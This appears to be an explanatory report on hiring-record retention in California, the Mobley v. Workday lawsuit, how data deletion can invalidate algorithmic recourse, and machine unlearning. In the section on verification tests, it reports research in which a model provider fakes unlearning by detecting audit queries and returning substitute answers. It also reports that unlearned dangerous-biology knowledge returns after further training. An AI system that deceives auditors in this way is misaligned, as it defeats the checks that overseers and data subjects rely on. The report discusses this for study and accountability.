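The four years run from the day the record was made or the day of the decision, whichever is later. Since January 2022, a state statute has required employers to keep applications and personnel records for four years, but until October 2025 the Council's regulations still required two years and did not mention automated-decision data. Once an employer learns of a complaint, it must also keep the applications and automated-decision data of every other candidate for the same position until the case and any appeals are over.

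Federal rules require private employers to keep hiring records for one year, or until the end of the case if someone files a charge. The federal one-year period and California's four-year period both make sense given the deadlines for complaining. A Californian generally has 300 days to file a federal charge, which is less than one year. Under FEHA, she has three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department and one more year to sue after the department permits it, for a total of four.

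California also requires employers to record each applicant's race, sex and national origin, separately from the application. An employer can keep the original forms or only statistical summaries. These records give a rejected applicant a much better chance of proving discrimination than the European borrower who was refused a loan, because that borrower's lender probably held no data on ethnic origin.

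### What applicants can have deleted

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has fully covered job applicants since 2023. It applies to companies with more than about $26 million in yearly revenue and to some that trade heavily in personal data. People can ask these companies to delete the personal information collected from them. An applicant's score arguably falls outside this right because the employer's software produced it.

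The company may keep what it needs to comply with a legal obligation, and the CCPA does not restrict its ability to defend legal claims. If the company refuses a deletion request for either reason, it must explain why, delete everything the exception doesn't cover, and use the rest only for the purpose that justified keeping it. This closely resembles restriction of processing under the GDPR, except that the applicant doesn't have to ask for it.

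The CCPA's minimisation rule requires a company's collection, use and retention of data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. A company that keeps an application for four years because the law requires it easily meets this standard, but it needs a new justification to keep the application for a fifth year if no complaint is pending.

### One applicant, month by month

Suppose a woman applies for a job at a large company in San Diego on 10 January 2027. The company's software gives her CV 41 points out of 100, the recruiter reads only the top 20 of 200 applications, and the company rejects her the same day. In February she asks the company to delete everything it has on her.

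| Data | The company's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Application and CV | Refuse | The four-year rule covers all applications |
| What the software read from the CV, and the score | Refuse | Automated-decision data |
| Her answers on race, sex and national origin | Refuse, unless a statistical summary already includes them | The company may keep summaries instead |
| Her profile in a pool of candidates for future jobs | Delete | The original application is enough for the four-year rule |
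| Job alerts and website tracking data | Delete | They played no part in the decision |

In month 19 a newspaper reports that the software marks down people with career gaps, who are more often women. She has a three-year gap. Her 300 days to file a federal charge ended in November 2027, and under the federal rule alone the company could have deleted her file in January 2028. But in month 20 she can still complain to the state, get permission to sue and go to court, and the company must still have her file, which shows whether the software detected the gap and what score it gave her. Once she complains, the company must also keep the other 199 applicants' data while the case is running, even after January 2031.

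The company's refusal to delete data in month 2 protects other people too. Suppose 120 men and 80 women applied, and the software passed 36 of the men (30%) and 12 of the women (15%). California has adopted federal guidelines that generally treat a group's pass rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here the women's rate is half the men's. If 30 of the rejected women had asked for deletion and the company had agreed, the surviving records would show 12 of 50 women passing (24%). That is exactly four-fifths of the men's rate, so it would generally no longer be treated as evidence of adverse impact.

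### Opt out, or appeal to a person

The applicant also has some newer rights under rules on automated decisions issued by the state's privacy agency, the CPPA. Companies must follow them from 1 January 2027, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they are narrower than the employment rules. The National Law Review explains that human review takes a decision outside the rules only if the reviewer can understand the software's output, reviews it and can change the result. The recruiter in San Diego could claim to have done this for the 20 applications he read, but hardly for the 180 he didn't read.

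Companies must tell people that they use automated decision-making technology and give them access to its logic, inputs and outputs. They must also let people opt out, with exceptions. One exception, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*, is for companies that let people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must have actual authority to override the software, according to Secure Privacy's *CPRA ADMT Regulations 2026*.

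If an applicant opts out before the software runs, a person has to judge her CV, and there is no score to dispute. A reviewer handling a later appeal needs the score and the data behind it, which the four-year rule requires the company to keep. The appeal is more useful for someone the software has already misjudged. Companies with thousands of applicants will presumably prefer appeals too, since most rejected people never appeal.

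Another exception could weaken both options in hiring. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out for software that it uses solely to assess whether someone can do the job, if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. But applicants often want to find out whether the software discriminates, and nobody can check that without the records of all the applicants.

### Mobley v. Workday

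The largest US lawsuit over hiring software shows why it matters who holds such records. Workday, based in California, supplies personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. Some rejections came outside business hours, within an hour of his application, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He had no score or reasons for the rejections, so their number and timing were his main evidence.

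In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let his main claims go ahead. They allege disparate impact, meaning that a tool disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025 she provisionally approved a collective action on age discrimination, a group lawsuit that people have to join individually. It is open to people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, according to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit.

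Applicants who contest these decisions need a record that they never see. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) lets the parties ask employers whether the AI recommended each person, but the plaintiffs must prove that it did not. Missing records therefore hurt the applicants, unlike in the Amsterdam case, where they hurt Uber.

Workday stores applicants' data on its servers, but its contracts make the employers the owners and bar Workday from looking at confidential information, except under a court order. In 2025 Judge Lin thought Workday could probably use that exception to get the data needed to notify people. A year later the plaintiffs asked for the data as evidence, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she found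 Workday did not control the data because it had no legal right to obtain them on demand. Meanwhile, some employers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. An applicant can therefore be sent from one company to the other while the retention period runs.

The same ruling let Workday withhold the results of its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. Favro writes in *AI Governance* that Workday shows these results only to people who need them for that advice. With the results withheld, the employers' raw records are more valuable, since an outside expert can use them to test the software.

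How many of those records survive depends on the retention period. Workday gave the plaintiffs' lawyers a list of its customers on 7 October 2025, about five years after the start of the period the collective covers. If every employer had deleted applications as soon as the law allowed, this is what the lawyers could have found that day:

| Retention period | Oldest surviving application | Share of the five years with records |
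|---|---|---|
| One year (federal rule) | October 2024 | 20% |
| Four years (California's rule) | October 2021 | 79% |

Many employers keep records for longer than they must. But the collective is nationwide, so the federal rule sets the only minimum retention period for many of its members' applications. The employers aren't defendants, so California's duty to preserve everything after a complaint doesn't obviously apply to them. The plaintiffs' lawyers had not sent any subpoenas by mid-January 2026, and Judge Lin criticised them for the delay in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

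Keeping records for longer also doesn't help if nobody collected the relevant data. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. California's rules would not have helped, since they require employers to record race, sex and national origin but not age. Graduation years could often substitute for ages, as Judge Lin suggested, but only if the employers have kept the CVs.

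In the latest ruling on the claims, on 22 June 2026, Judge Lin allowed those under FEHA to proceed, even for applicants living outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, whatever its customers did. If the court ultimately decides that Workday acted as the employers' agent, the duty to keep decision data for four years would presumably bind Workday too. Records would then be less likely to be lost between vendor and employer, although a duty to keep data doesn't by itself oblige a company to hand it over.

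On 10 November Workday asked the judge to dissolve the age collective and refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that "there is no evidence" its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined the collective. It also says that plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That is a fair challenge to a case built on applicants' own accounts, and records of the scores would be the best way to answer it. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

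### The case against four years

The strongest objection is that keeping data longer exposes more people to a breach. A company that receives 10,000 applications a year holds data on 10,000 people under a one-year rule and 40,000 under a four-year rule, and nearly all of them never worked there. In 2025, two security researchers got into the hiring chatbot that McDonald's restaurants use by trying the password "123456", and could have reached as many as 64 million records.

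Better storage partly addresses this problem. After filling a job, an employer could restrict access to the applications and keep the names in a separate file. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* conceded that they did not need applicants' names from the employers for their statistics, so an expert could test the software without the names. But an individual who sues needs their name linked to their application again. The employer also can't keep only the values that the software used, because California's rule covers the whole application.

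Employers may also be tempted to reuse the data they must store. Fetch, one of the disputed Workday features, searches past applicants for people who might suit a new job. Some will be glad to be contacted, but others may not want a recruiter to see a three-year-old CV or a score that was wrong at the time. The CCPA bars such reuse once someone has asked for deletion and the employer has kept the file only because the law requires it. Applicants who never ask are protected only by the general minimisation rule. SCHUFA's archive raised a similar problem, and a ban on reusing expired applications without consent would address it with little loss of evidence.

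Small employers can store applications cheaply. A company with six staff that gets 150 applications a year, at 200 kilobytes each, would need about 120 megabytes for four years of them. Keeping the scores is harder. If the company changes its hiring software in the second year, the old vendor may close the account and delete the scores before anyone has exported them. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), written for employers, warns that keeping only the application forms is not enough, and that a plaintiff or an enforcement agency may be able to infer adverse impact from missing data. That is a severe consequence for a company that forgot to export its scores. Requiring vendors to provide a standard export would be fairer than leaving each customer to ask for one.

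Most small employers fall below the CCPA's revenue threshold, so their applicants have no right under it to deletion, an opt-out or a human appeal. The applicants' data still stay on file for four years, with no accompanying rule on reuse.

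## When deleting training data changes the advice a person was given

Deleting training data can make advice about a future decision wrong, even when the deleted data concern somebody else. Suppose a lender refuses a man a loan and tells him what to change before he applies again. He spends a year making all the changes. Meanwhile, other customers have their data erased, and the lender retrains its model without that data. The new model still refuses him. Researchers call such advice "recourse" and this failure "recourse invalidation."

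### A small example

The lender considers only income and savings, both in tens of thousands of euros. It calculates a score of 2 × income + 1 × savings and approves anyone who scores at least 10. The man earns €30,000 and has saved €20,000, so his numbers are (3, 2) and his score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8.

He needs two more points. The smallest sufficient change, measured as a straight-line distance, raises income by twice as much as savings, because income has twice the weight. Raising income by 0.8 and savings by 0.4 adds 1.6 + 0.4 = 2 points. The lender advises him to reach (3.8, 2.4), or €38,000 in income and €24,000 in savings, which scores 10.

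Then the lender deletes some former customers' data and retrains. The weights become 1.9 and 1.05, each changing by only 5%. The man returns with the income and savings he was aiming for and scores 1.9 × 3.8 + 1.05 × 2.4 = 9.74, so the lender refuses him again.

His advice was fragile because it was the smallest change that would work, which put him exactly on the pass mark. If the weights had moved the other way, to 2.1 and 0.95, he would have scored 10.26 and got the loan. Under the lender's new weights, the right advice a year earlier would have been to reach about €38,900 in income and €24,900 in savings, which is €900 more than he has of each.

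### The worst case

The question of how much deletion can harm such advice goes back to Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*. They looked for the few people whose deletion would make the most advice fail. Their main method, a greedy search, tries deleting each person in turn, works out how many pieces of advice would fail, and picks the person whose deletion does the most damage. It then repeats the search among those who remain, up to 14 deletions.

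The researchers' main tests used data on 21,790 American law students, whose first-year grades the model predicts, and on people with credit lines secured on their homes. Anyone who scored below the median needed advice, and the advice failed if the retrained model scored them below the median even after they followed it. The researchers tried a linear model and a mathematical approximation of a very wide neural network, and later added other models and data on hospital patients and criminal defendants.

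The paper's abstract reports that removing as few as two people from the training data can invalidate up to 95% of the advice. The figure of two should be treated with caution, because the introduction gives one, and the results give five for the linear model and about nine for the neural one. Even nine is a tiny number, so the finding holds despite the inconsistency.

They also prove that, for a linear model, one deletion can change the score at the advised point by at most the length of that point multiplied by the length of the change in the weights. In the small example, the advised point (3.8, 2.4) has length 4.49 and the change in weights (0.1, 0.05) has length 0.112, so the limit is about 0.50. The man's score fell by 0.26.

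Deleting a person's data changes the model's weights most when the data is unusual and the model predicts that person's outcome badly. An example might be a customer with a very high income who never repaid. When the researchers left the 15 most influential people out of the training data from the start, the share of failed advice fell by at most six percentage points. That is a modest gain, and a model trained without unusual customers will probably judge unusual applicants worse.

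### Ordinary deletion requests

The 95% figure is a worst case and almost no guide to what usually happens, because in practice nobody picks the deletions to do as much harm as possible. If two of 20,000 customers asked for erasure at random, the chance that they were the single worst pair would be about one in 200 million. Other pairs may do nearly as much damage, so the real risk is higher, but Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested random deletions and found them far less harmful.

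The benchmark in *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) is a better guide to the usual case. It changes small neural networks in eight ways and counts how many predictions flip. Randomly deleting 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data flipped 1.87% of predictions on average, while training on the same data from a different random starting point flipped 4.57%. A lender that honours an erasure request by retraining from scratch may therefore invalidate more old advice through the new starting point than through the missing data. It can avoid the effect of the new starting point by reusing the old one.

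Even a flip rate of 2% can be harmful, because predictions flip mostly near the pass mark, where smallest-change advice puts people. Across all eight kinds of change, advice from the standard method remained valid in only 52% to 68% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Real requests aren't random either. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, point out that people can react to earlier changes in a model and can act together, as when a guild of novelists votes to withdraw all its members' books. In image classification, requests they designed to harm a model did clearly more damage than random ones. Those requests were meant to make the model less accurate, not to spoil advice, so the result applies only loosely here. Still, it seems likely that customers who defaulted are keener than others to have their records erased, and that some of them will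 be the unusual cases whose deletion changes the model's weights.

Lenders also delete on a schedule, which may matter more than deletion requests. A lender that erases every file older than five years removes a whole group of customers at once, perhaps all those who borrowed before a recession. Neither the random nor the worst-case experiments simulate this kind of deletion.

### Advice with a safety margin

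The lender could instead give advice that leaves some margin for later deletions. In *Towards Bridging the Gaps*, Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023) treated this as an optimisation problem of finding the smallest change that would still earn approval whichever *k* people the lender deleted from its *n* training records. Solving the problem directly is impractical, because with 1,000 records and five deletions there are more than eight trillion possible models to check.

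They replace the eight trillion checks with one. For each person in the training data, they estimate how much removing her would raise or lower the score at a proposed point. They then add up the *k* most harmful effects and require the score to stay above the pass mark after subtracting that total and a small allowance for estimation error.

For logistic regression, a common and fairly simple scoring model, they prove that advice found this way stays valid after any *k* deletions if the allowance is large enough and a solution exists. The extra effort it demands is at most proportional to *k/n*, where *n* is the number of records, so it is close to zero when there are many records and few deletions. They prove something similar for more complex models, under conditions they acknowledge neural networks may well not meet.

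The price in their experiments varied a great deal. They measured the size of the advised change with and without protection:

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary advice | Protected advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 1.35 | 1.6 |
| COMPAS (defendants) | Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| Adult (census data) | Logistic regression | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.1 |
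| German Credit | Neural network | 1.18 | 2.76 | 2.3 |
| COMPAS (defendants) | Neural network | 0.97 | 3.07 | 3.2 |
| Adult (census data) | Neural network | 1.00 | 4.06 | 4.1 |

Advice that holds is worth a tenth more effort but not four times as much, and at four times the effort many people would give up. The man in the example would need about 13% more effort, because the advice that passes under both sets of weights is the €38,900 and €24,900 he should have been given.

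With logistic regression, the protected advice stayed valid in nearly every test. But Krishna and colleagues deleted between 0.5% and 5% of the records at random, without looking for the worst deletions, so only the proof addresses the worst case. They also set the allowance for error to zero in the experiments, which the proof doesn't cover. The lender has to guess *k*, the number of deletions, in advance. On the smallest dataset, advice built for few deletions became slightly less reliable when there were more.

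Later work mostly treats deletion as one of many reasons a model changes. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for advice that holds across many models that fit the data almost equally well, and *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) guarantees that advice stays valid for model changes up to a stated size. A guarantee for one kind of change may not cover another. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested one method designed for small adjustments to a model's parameters. On a breast cancer dataset, its advice survived 94% of those adjustments but only 11% of retrainings from a new starting point. The most reliable method in their comparison kept at least 99.4% of its advice valid throughout, usually by asking people to make larger changes.

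That extra effort isn't spread evenly across groups. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, prove for sufficiently flexible models that sturdier advice has to steer people towards regions of the data where good outcomes dominate, and these tend to reflect how the majority lives. In hiring, that could mean telling a self-taught programmer to get a degree. In most of their 36 fairness datasets, sturdier advice went with a larger gap between groups in the effort required. So a method that protects applicants from the effects of other people's deletions may require the most extra effort from minority applicants.

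### Making the lender keep its word

Ganesh and colleagues think the lender should carry part of the burden. When it retrains, it can usually produce several models that are about equally accurate, and it could deploy the one under which the most old advice still works. If a piece of advice has an independent 50% chance of working under each model, the chance that it works under at least one of ten is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. But the lender deploys a single model for everybody, and a model that preserves one applicant's advice may invalidate another's. In the experiments, choosing among ten models helped and choosing among 100 helped more, but some advice still failed.

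A simpler solution needs no new algorithm. The lender could promise the man, "If you reach €38,000 and €24,000 within 12 months, and nothing else has got worse, we will approve this loan," and keep that promise even if its new model would refuse him. This seems to be the best solution for ordinary loans. A man who scores 9.74 is almost as good a risk as one who scores 10, so the lender loses little. Suppose 100 people follow their advice, the new model would narrowly refuse 40 of them, and 12% of those 40 would default, compared with 10% of people who just pass. By approving those 40, the lender would see about one more default than if it had lent to 40 people who just passed.

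The promise is also compatible with erasure, because the lender only needs to keep the two target figures and the date, which don't describe any former customer. If it honoured old advice by running the old model instead, it would have to keep a model trained on the data it had just deleted.

A time limit is necessary because advice can become outdated even when no data is deleted. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) makes this point for fields with trends, such as the skills that employers want. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) covers cases where places are limited. In its example, a system accepts the best two of four applicants and tells the other two to reach 0.51, the score that was just enough. Both do, but a stronger newcomer has also applied, so one of the two is rejected again. Ceccon and colleagues train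 software to set targets that should hold for a fixed period, so that people know how long they have. A plain promise doesn't work in such competitions, because a university with 100 places can't admit all 150 people who followed its advice. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), which simulates the same problem, found that advice was rarely reliable over time and warned that it can amount to a false promise.

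The moral case for keeping one's word is fairly strong. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* that recourse supports trust and people's ability to plan their lives over time. Someone who takes a second job for a year to reach €38,000 has trusted the lender and planned around its advice.

The legal case for holding a lender to its earlier advice is weaker. Pawelczyk et al. and Krishna et al. both present failed advice as a clash between the rights to erasure and explanation, but the GDPR's rules on access and automated decisions concern the decision the lender has already taken. "With €8,000 more income and €4,000 more savings, you would have passed in January" remains true after the lender retrains its model. Even the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case concerns the past result. Neither Article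 15 nor Article 22 obliges the lender to decide the same way next year. A lender that wrote "you will get the loan if" may have bound itself under contract or consumer law, depending on the wording and the country.

If the lender has made such a promise, it has a good reason to store the advice until the promise expires, and storage limitation doesn't prevent this. Without such a promise, it may delete the advice along with the refused application. The lender in the first example did that after six months, which is less time than many people need to get a pay rise. An applicant who plans to follow the advice should therefore keep the letter.

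## Machine unlearning: what can be removed from a model and what is lost

The lender in the last example retrained its model after other customers had their data erased. If it had only deleted their rows from its database, the model would have kept what it had learned from them. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. This can protect the customers who asked for erasure, but it also replaces the model that made everyone else's decisions.

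### Why a deleted row leaves its influence

Suppose a lender's model is a single number, the default rate among past borrowers who had an unpaid debt. Of 100 such borrowers, 20 defaulted, so the number is 20%. One of the 20 asks the lender to erase his data, and the lender deletes his row. The database now holds 99 borrowers and 19 defaults, but the model still uses 20%, which his default helped to produce. Here the lender can easily recalculate the rate and get 19.2%.

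A neural network is much harder to correct. As Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning*, training changes the network's weights in many small steps, each using a small random batch of data. Every step builds on the ones before, so the borrower's row affects a few steps directly and all later steps indirectly. The researchers knew of no efficient way to calculate the row's effect afterwards. The lender can return to the earlier model only if it saved a copy before training on his row.

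### Retraining the whole model, or a twentieth of it

The surest method is to delete the row from the training data and train a new model from scratch on the rest. This takes little compute for a scoring formula with a few weights, but often too much to be practical for a large language model.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed sharded training to reduce the retraining that a deletion requires. The lender divides its data into, say, 20 equal shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each borrower's row is in only one shard, so deleting it means retraining one model on about 5% of the data. The lender can also divide each shard into 50 slices, add them to the training one at a time, and save a copy of the model before adding each slice. If the deleted row is in slice 30, retraining starts from the copy saved before that slice.

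The method worked well on simple tasks and badly on a hard one:

| Task | Deletion requests | Speed compared with full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times as fast | Under 2 percentage points |
| Reading house numbers in photos | 18 | 2.45 times as fast | Under 2 percentage points |
| Recognising many kinds of object (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 times as fast | 19.45 percentage points |

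Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. On the hard task, starting from a model already trained on other images cut the accuracy loss to about two points. The time saved also shrinks as requests accumulate. With 20 shards, eight random requests handled together would affect about seven shards on average, and 60 would affect 19.

A company can save more time by putting the people most likely to request deletion into the same few shards, which *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) also covers. But if young customers ask most often, one or two of the 20 models will learn mainly from young people. That could change the outcome of the vote for them, so anyone checking the lender for discrimination should know how it assigned people to shards.

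Sharding helps people who challenge decisions, because one deletion can change only one of the 20 votes. If 14 models voted to refuse an applicant, at least 13 would still refuse her after somebody else's deletion. A lender that stored the vote could show that this deletion did not change her result. But the lender has to choose sharding before it trains, because nobody can divide a finished model into shards.

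### Approximate unlearning and the formal test

Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead. Some train it further on the remaining data, and others train it in reverse on the deleted data to make it worse at predicting that data.

The formal test compares the result with a model that never used the deleted data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) requires the ratio between the likelihoods of producing a given model in these two ways to be close to one. A looser version adds a small allowance, δ. For any set *S* of possible models:

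Pr[unlearned model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in *S*] + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. The smaller ε is, the more alike they have to be. Suppose that if the model were fully retrained many times with different random choices, 10% of the resulting models would refuse a certain applicant. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring δ, the unlearned model would have a chance of about 9% to 11% of refusing her. With ε = 1, the range is about 4% to 27%, which gives little assurance to an applicant near the pass mark.

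*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) used a guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Its method limits the size of each weight change and adds random noise until that guarantee holds, then trains on the remaining data to recover accuracy. One of its test networks had about 4,000 weights, whereas many language models have billions.

Many faster methods offer no guarantee. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, measured how far some of them fall short. In each run, their auditor trains a model on a fixed set of data plus a random half of some extra batches, then applies the unlearning method to remove that half. The auditor then guesses from the resulting model which extra batches were removed and which were never used in training. If unlearning works, the guesses should be little better than chance. The more often they are right, the larger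 ε must be.

Methods with a formal guarantee passed the audit on small photos and Shakespeare's text, with very small lower limits on ε. For methods without one, the limit often exceeded 50 or 60. Since e^50 is about 5 followed by 21 zeros, a guarantee that weak would allow practically any difference. But the audit can only refute a claim of unlearning, since a low result may just mean that the auditor guessed badly. It also tests a method in general, so it cannot show that a lender applied the method to one borrower's row.

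### Removing data or suppressing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing the influence of data from a model's weights and suppressing what the model produces. Retraining a model without a person's data removes that influence, while adding a filter that stops a chatbot from answering questions about the person only suppresses its output.

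Removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs are not substitutes for each other. The image generator CommonCanvas learned only from openly licensed pictures but can still draw something like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's own photos of him. A lender that removes a defaulter's row may still give him a low score when he applies again, because borrowers like him defaulted. His erasure request has worked, even if he hoped for a better score. Suppression can require keeping the data, since a filter that blocks a man's name has to store the name.

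Bogen and colleagues doubted that unlearning would ever fully satisfy the law. Most unlearning methods for language models only suppress information, but a person who asks for erasure usually wants it removed.

### What comes back, and what gets damaged

Experiments since then mostly support them. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, concludes that current methods "suppress rather than erase" what a model has learned. The clearest sign is that removed knowledge returns when someone trains the model further. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a model that had answered 64.4% of questions about dangerous biology correctly. Unlearning cut this to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training on five examples from the data the model was meant to keep raised the score back to 62.4%.

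In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a language model forget ten of the authors, trained it on harmless material, and then asked it for the ten authors' full names. When the unlearning consisted of 50 steps of training in reverse, later training on other facts about the ten authors did not bring back any names. A little training on questions about different authors' full names did, because those questions had the same form as the forgotten ones. The forgetting lasted better when the data was reworded in many ways before unlearning.

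A company that regularly updates its model could restore what it had removed. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested withstood further training, and that nearly all the removed biology performance returned after 200 steps. It suggests saving the weight change that removed the knowledge and reapplying it after each update. This takes little compute, but the saved change is itself a record of what the company removed.

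More encouragingly, a method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) kept accuracy on the forgotten facts at 3% after further training. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten questions from two of five topics. Accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000.

Some reported failures may also come from the tests. Feng and colleagues point out that an attack can teach the model the answers. Getting 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions right takes roughly 1,430 bits of information, and an optimised prompt of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) can hold about 1,500. They also found that training a model on some of the invented people improved its answers about others it had never seen. This is a good objection to multiple-choice tests but a much weaker one to the experiment with the authors' names, because a model can hardly learn one invented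 author's exact full name from questions about other authors.

These experiments concern facts that a language model can recite. A credit model does not recite facts, so the results are limited evidence of whether a deleted borrower's influence on a score would return. They are more relevant to an employer or lender that uses a language model to read applications.

Unlearning can also damage a model's other abilities. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 methods and found that some can harm a model's writing more than multiple-choice scores show. In one example, two methods looked equally successful because both changed a correct answer B to D, but the models behaved differently when they had to write an answer. A hiring tool that summarises CVs could pass a multiple-choice test and still begin to misdescribe applicants unconnected to the deletion.

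### Tests that a provider can pass without removing anything

A model's weights aren't proof of which data it was trained on. The 20% in the first example could come from 20 defaults among 100 borrowers or from ten among 50, so a borrower can't tell from it whether his own default is included. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that the same problem arises in much larger models, where two datasets with no record in common can produce practically identical weights. An auditor therefore has to examine the procedure that produced the weights.

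Many checks look at the model's answers about the deleted data, but the provider controls those answers. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows how a provider could fake them. When someone queries a record that the provider claims to have unlearned, the system detects this and returns an answer taken from a similar record that was never in the training data, leaving the model unchanged. This fooled the checks in 97.7% of cases on average. A related method, for requests to forget a whole category, fooled them in 97.0%.

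Their own check compares how the old and new models process the deleted data internally, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. But the main experiments used image models and deleted either a whole category, such as all the photos of one person, or a tenth of the samples. They don't show whether the check would detect the removal of a single record, such as one borrower's row.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

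How much of this matters legally depends on whether the model itself counts as personal data. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, issued in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority, says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because such data may remain "absorbed" in its weights. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract their data from the model or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

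The company has to prove this with documents, including its test results. The EDPB adds that passing tests against known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks. If an authority can't confirm the claim from the documentation, it may find the company in breach of the accountability principle.

If a lender's model is anonymous, the GDPR does not cover the model, but it still covers the data of applicants the lender scores with it. With an anonymous model, the lender can delete a borrower's row, leave the model unchanged and keep old versions indefinitely. If the model isn't anonymous, the right to erasure could extend to its weights, although lawyers still dispute this. The EDPB mentions unlearning only among voluntary safeguards, for example when people report that a model repeats their data. Its opinion therefore doesn't clearly entitle every borrower who requests erasure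 to a retrained model.

Authorities can fine a company that trained a model unlawfully, restrict the processing or order the company to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, they can order the erasure of the whole dataset or of the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and an authority can take into account that the company could retrain instead.

### American orders to delete models

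The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the first was Cambridge Analytica, the political data firm, which had to delete any algorithm that came even partly from illegally collected Facebook data. In January 2021 the FTC reached a settlement with the photo app Everalbum, which had allegedly kept users' content after promising to delete it when they closed their accounts. Everalbum had 90 days to delete all models built even partly on the improperly obtained data. A year later, under its new name Paravision, it reported that it had done so.

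Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty* reports that FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the deletion order a "course correction" because the company could not keep what it gained from its alleged conduct. Later orders covered a children's diet app and Amazon's Ring cameras. The news site CyberScoop counted five cases by the time of the Ring settlement.

The FTC now seems to be moving away from this remedy. In March 2026 commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as "more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). The FTC has also set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because the order burdened innovation (Hogan Lovells, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). However, it still orders companies to delete data.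 In June 2026 it told an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach exposed the data of more than 10.1 million students (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026).

Deleting a model takes away something the company should not have built, but it can also destroy evidence. If a face recognition model had wrongly identified a man as a shoplifter, he would have 90 days to have the model tested, and he might not yet know that it existed. A regulator could preserve the evidence by taking a sealed copy of the model before the company deletes its own.

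### Appealing against a model that no longer exists

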